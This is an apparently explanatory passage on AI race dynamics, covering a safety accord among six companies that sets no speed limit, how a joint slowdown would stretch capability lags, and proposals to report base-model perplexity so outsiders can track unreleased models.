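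Six companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence that month. The accord provides for safety controls and audits, but Gan notes that it sets no limit on speed. In his model it does not slow the race, because each company still gains as much by going faster.

If the companies did slow down together, lags could lengthen without the leader pulling further ahead in capability. At half the usual pace, a gap that normally takes three months to close would take six.

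Better measurements of unreleased models would help with most of these problems. OpenAI has published the perplexity of its base models over time and proposed it as a way to track and pace progress, according to thezvi in *AI #197*. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. If every developer reported perplexity on the same text, including for unreleased models, outsiders could compare companies without waiting for launches. But base models have not yet gone through reinforcement learning, so their perplexity would not have shown most of the improvement that o1 made in 2024.
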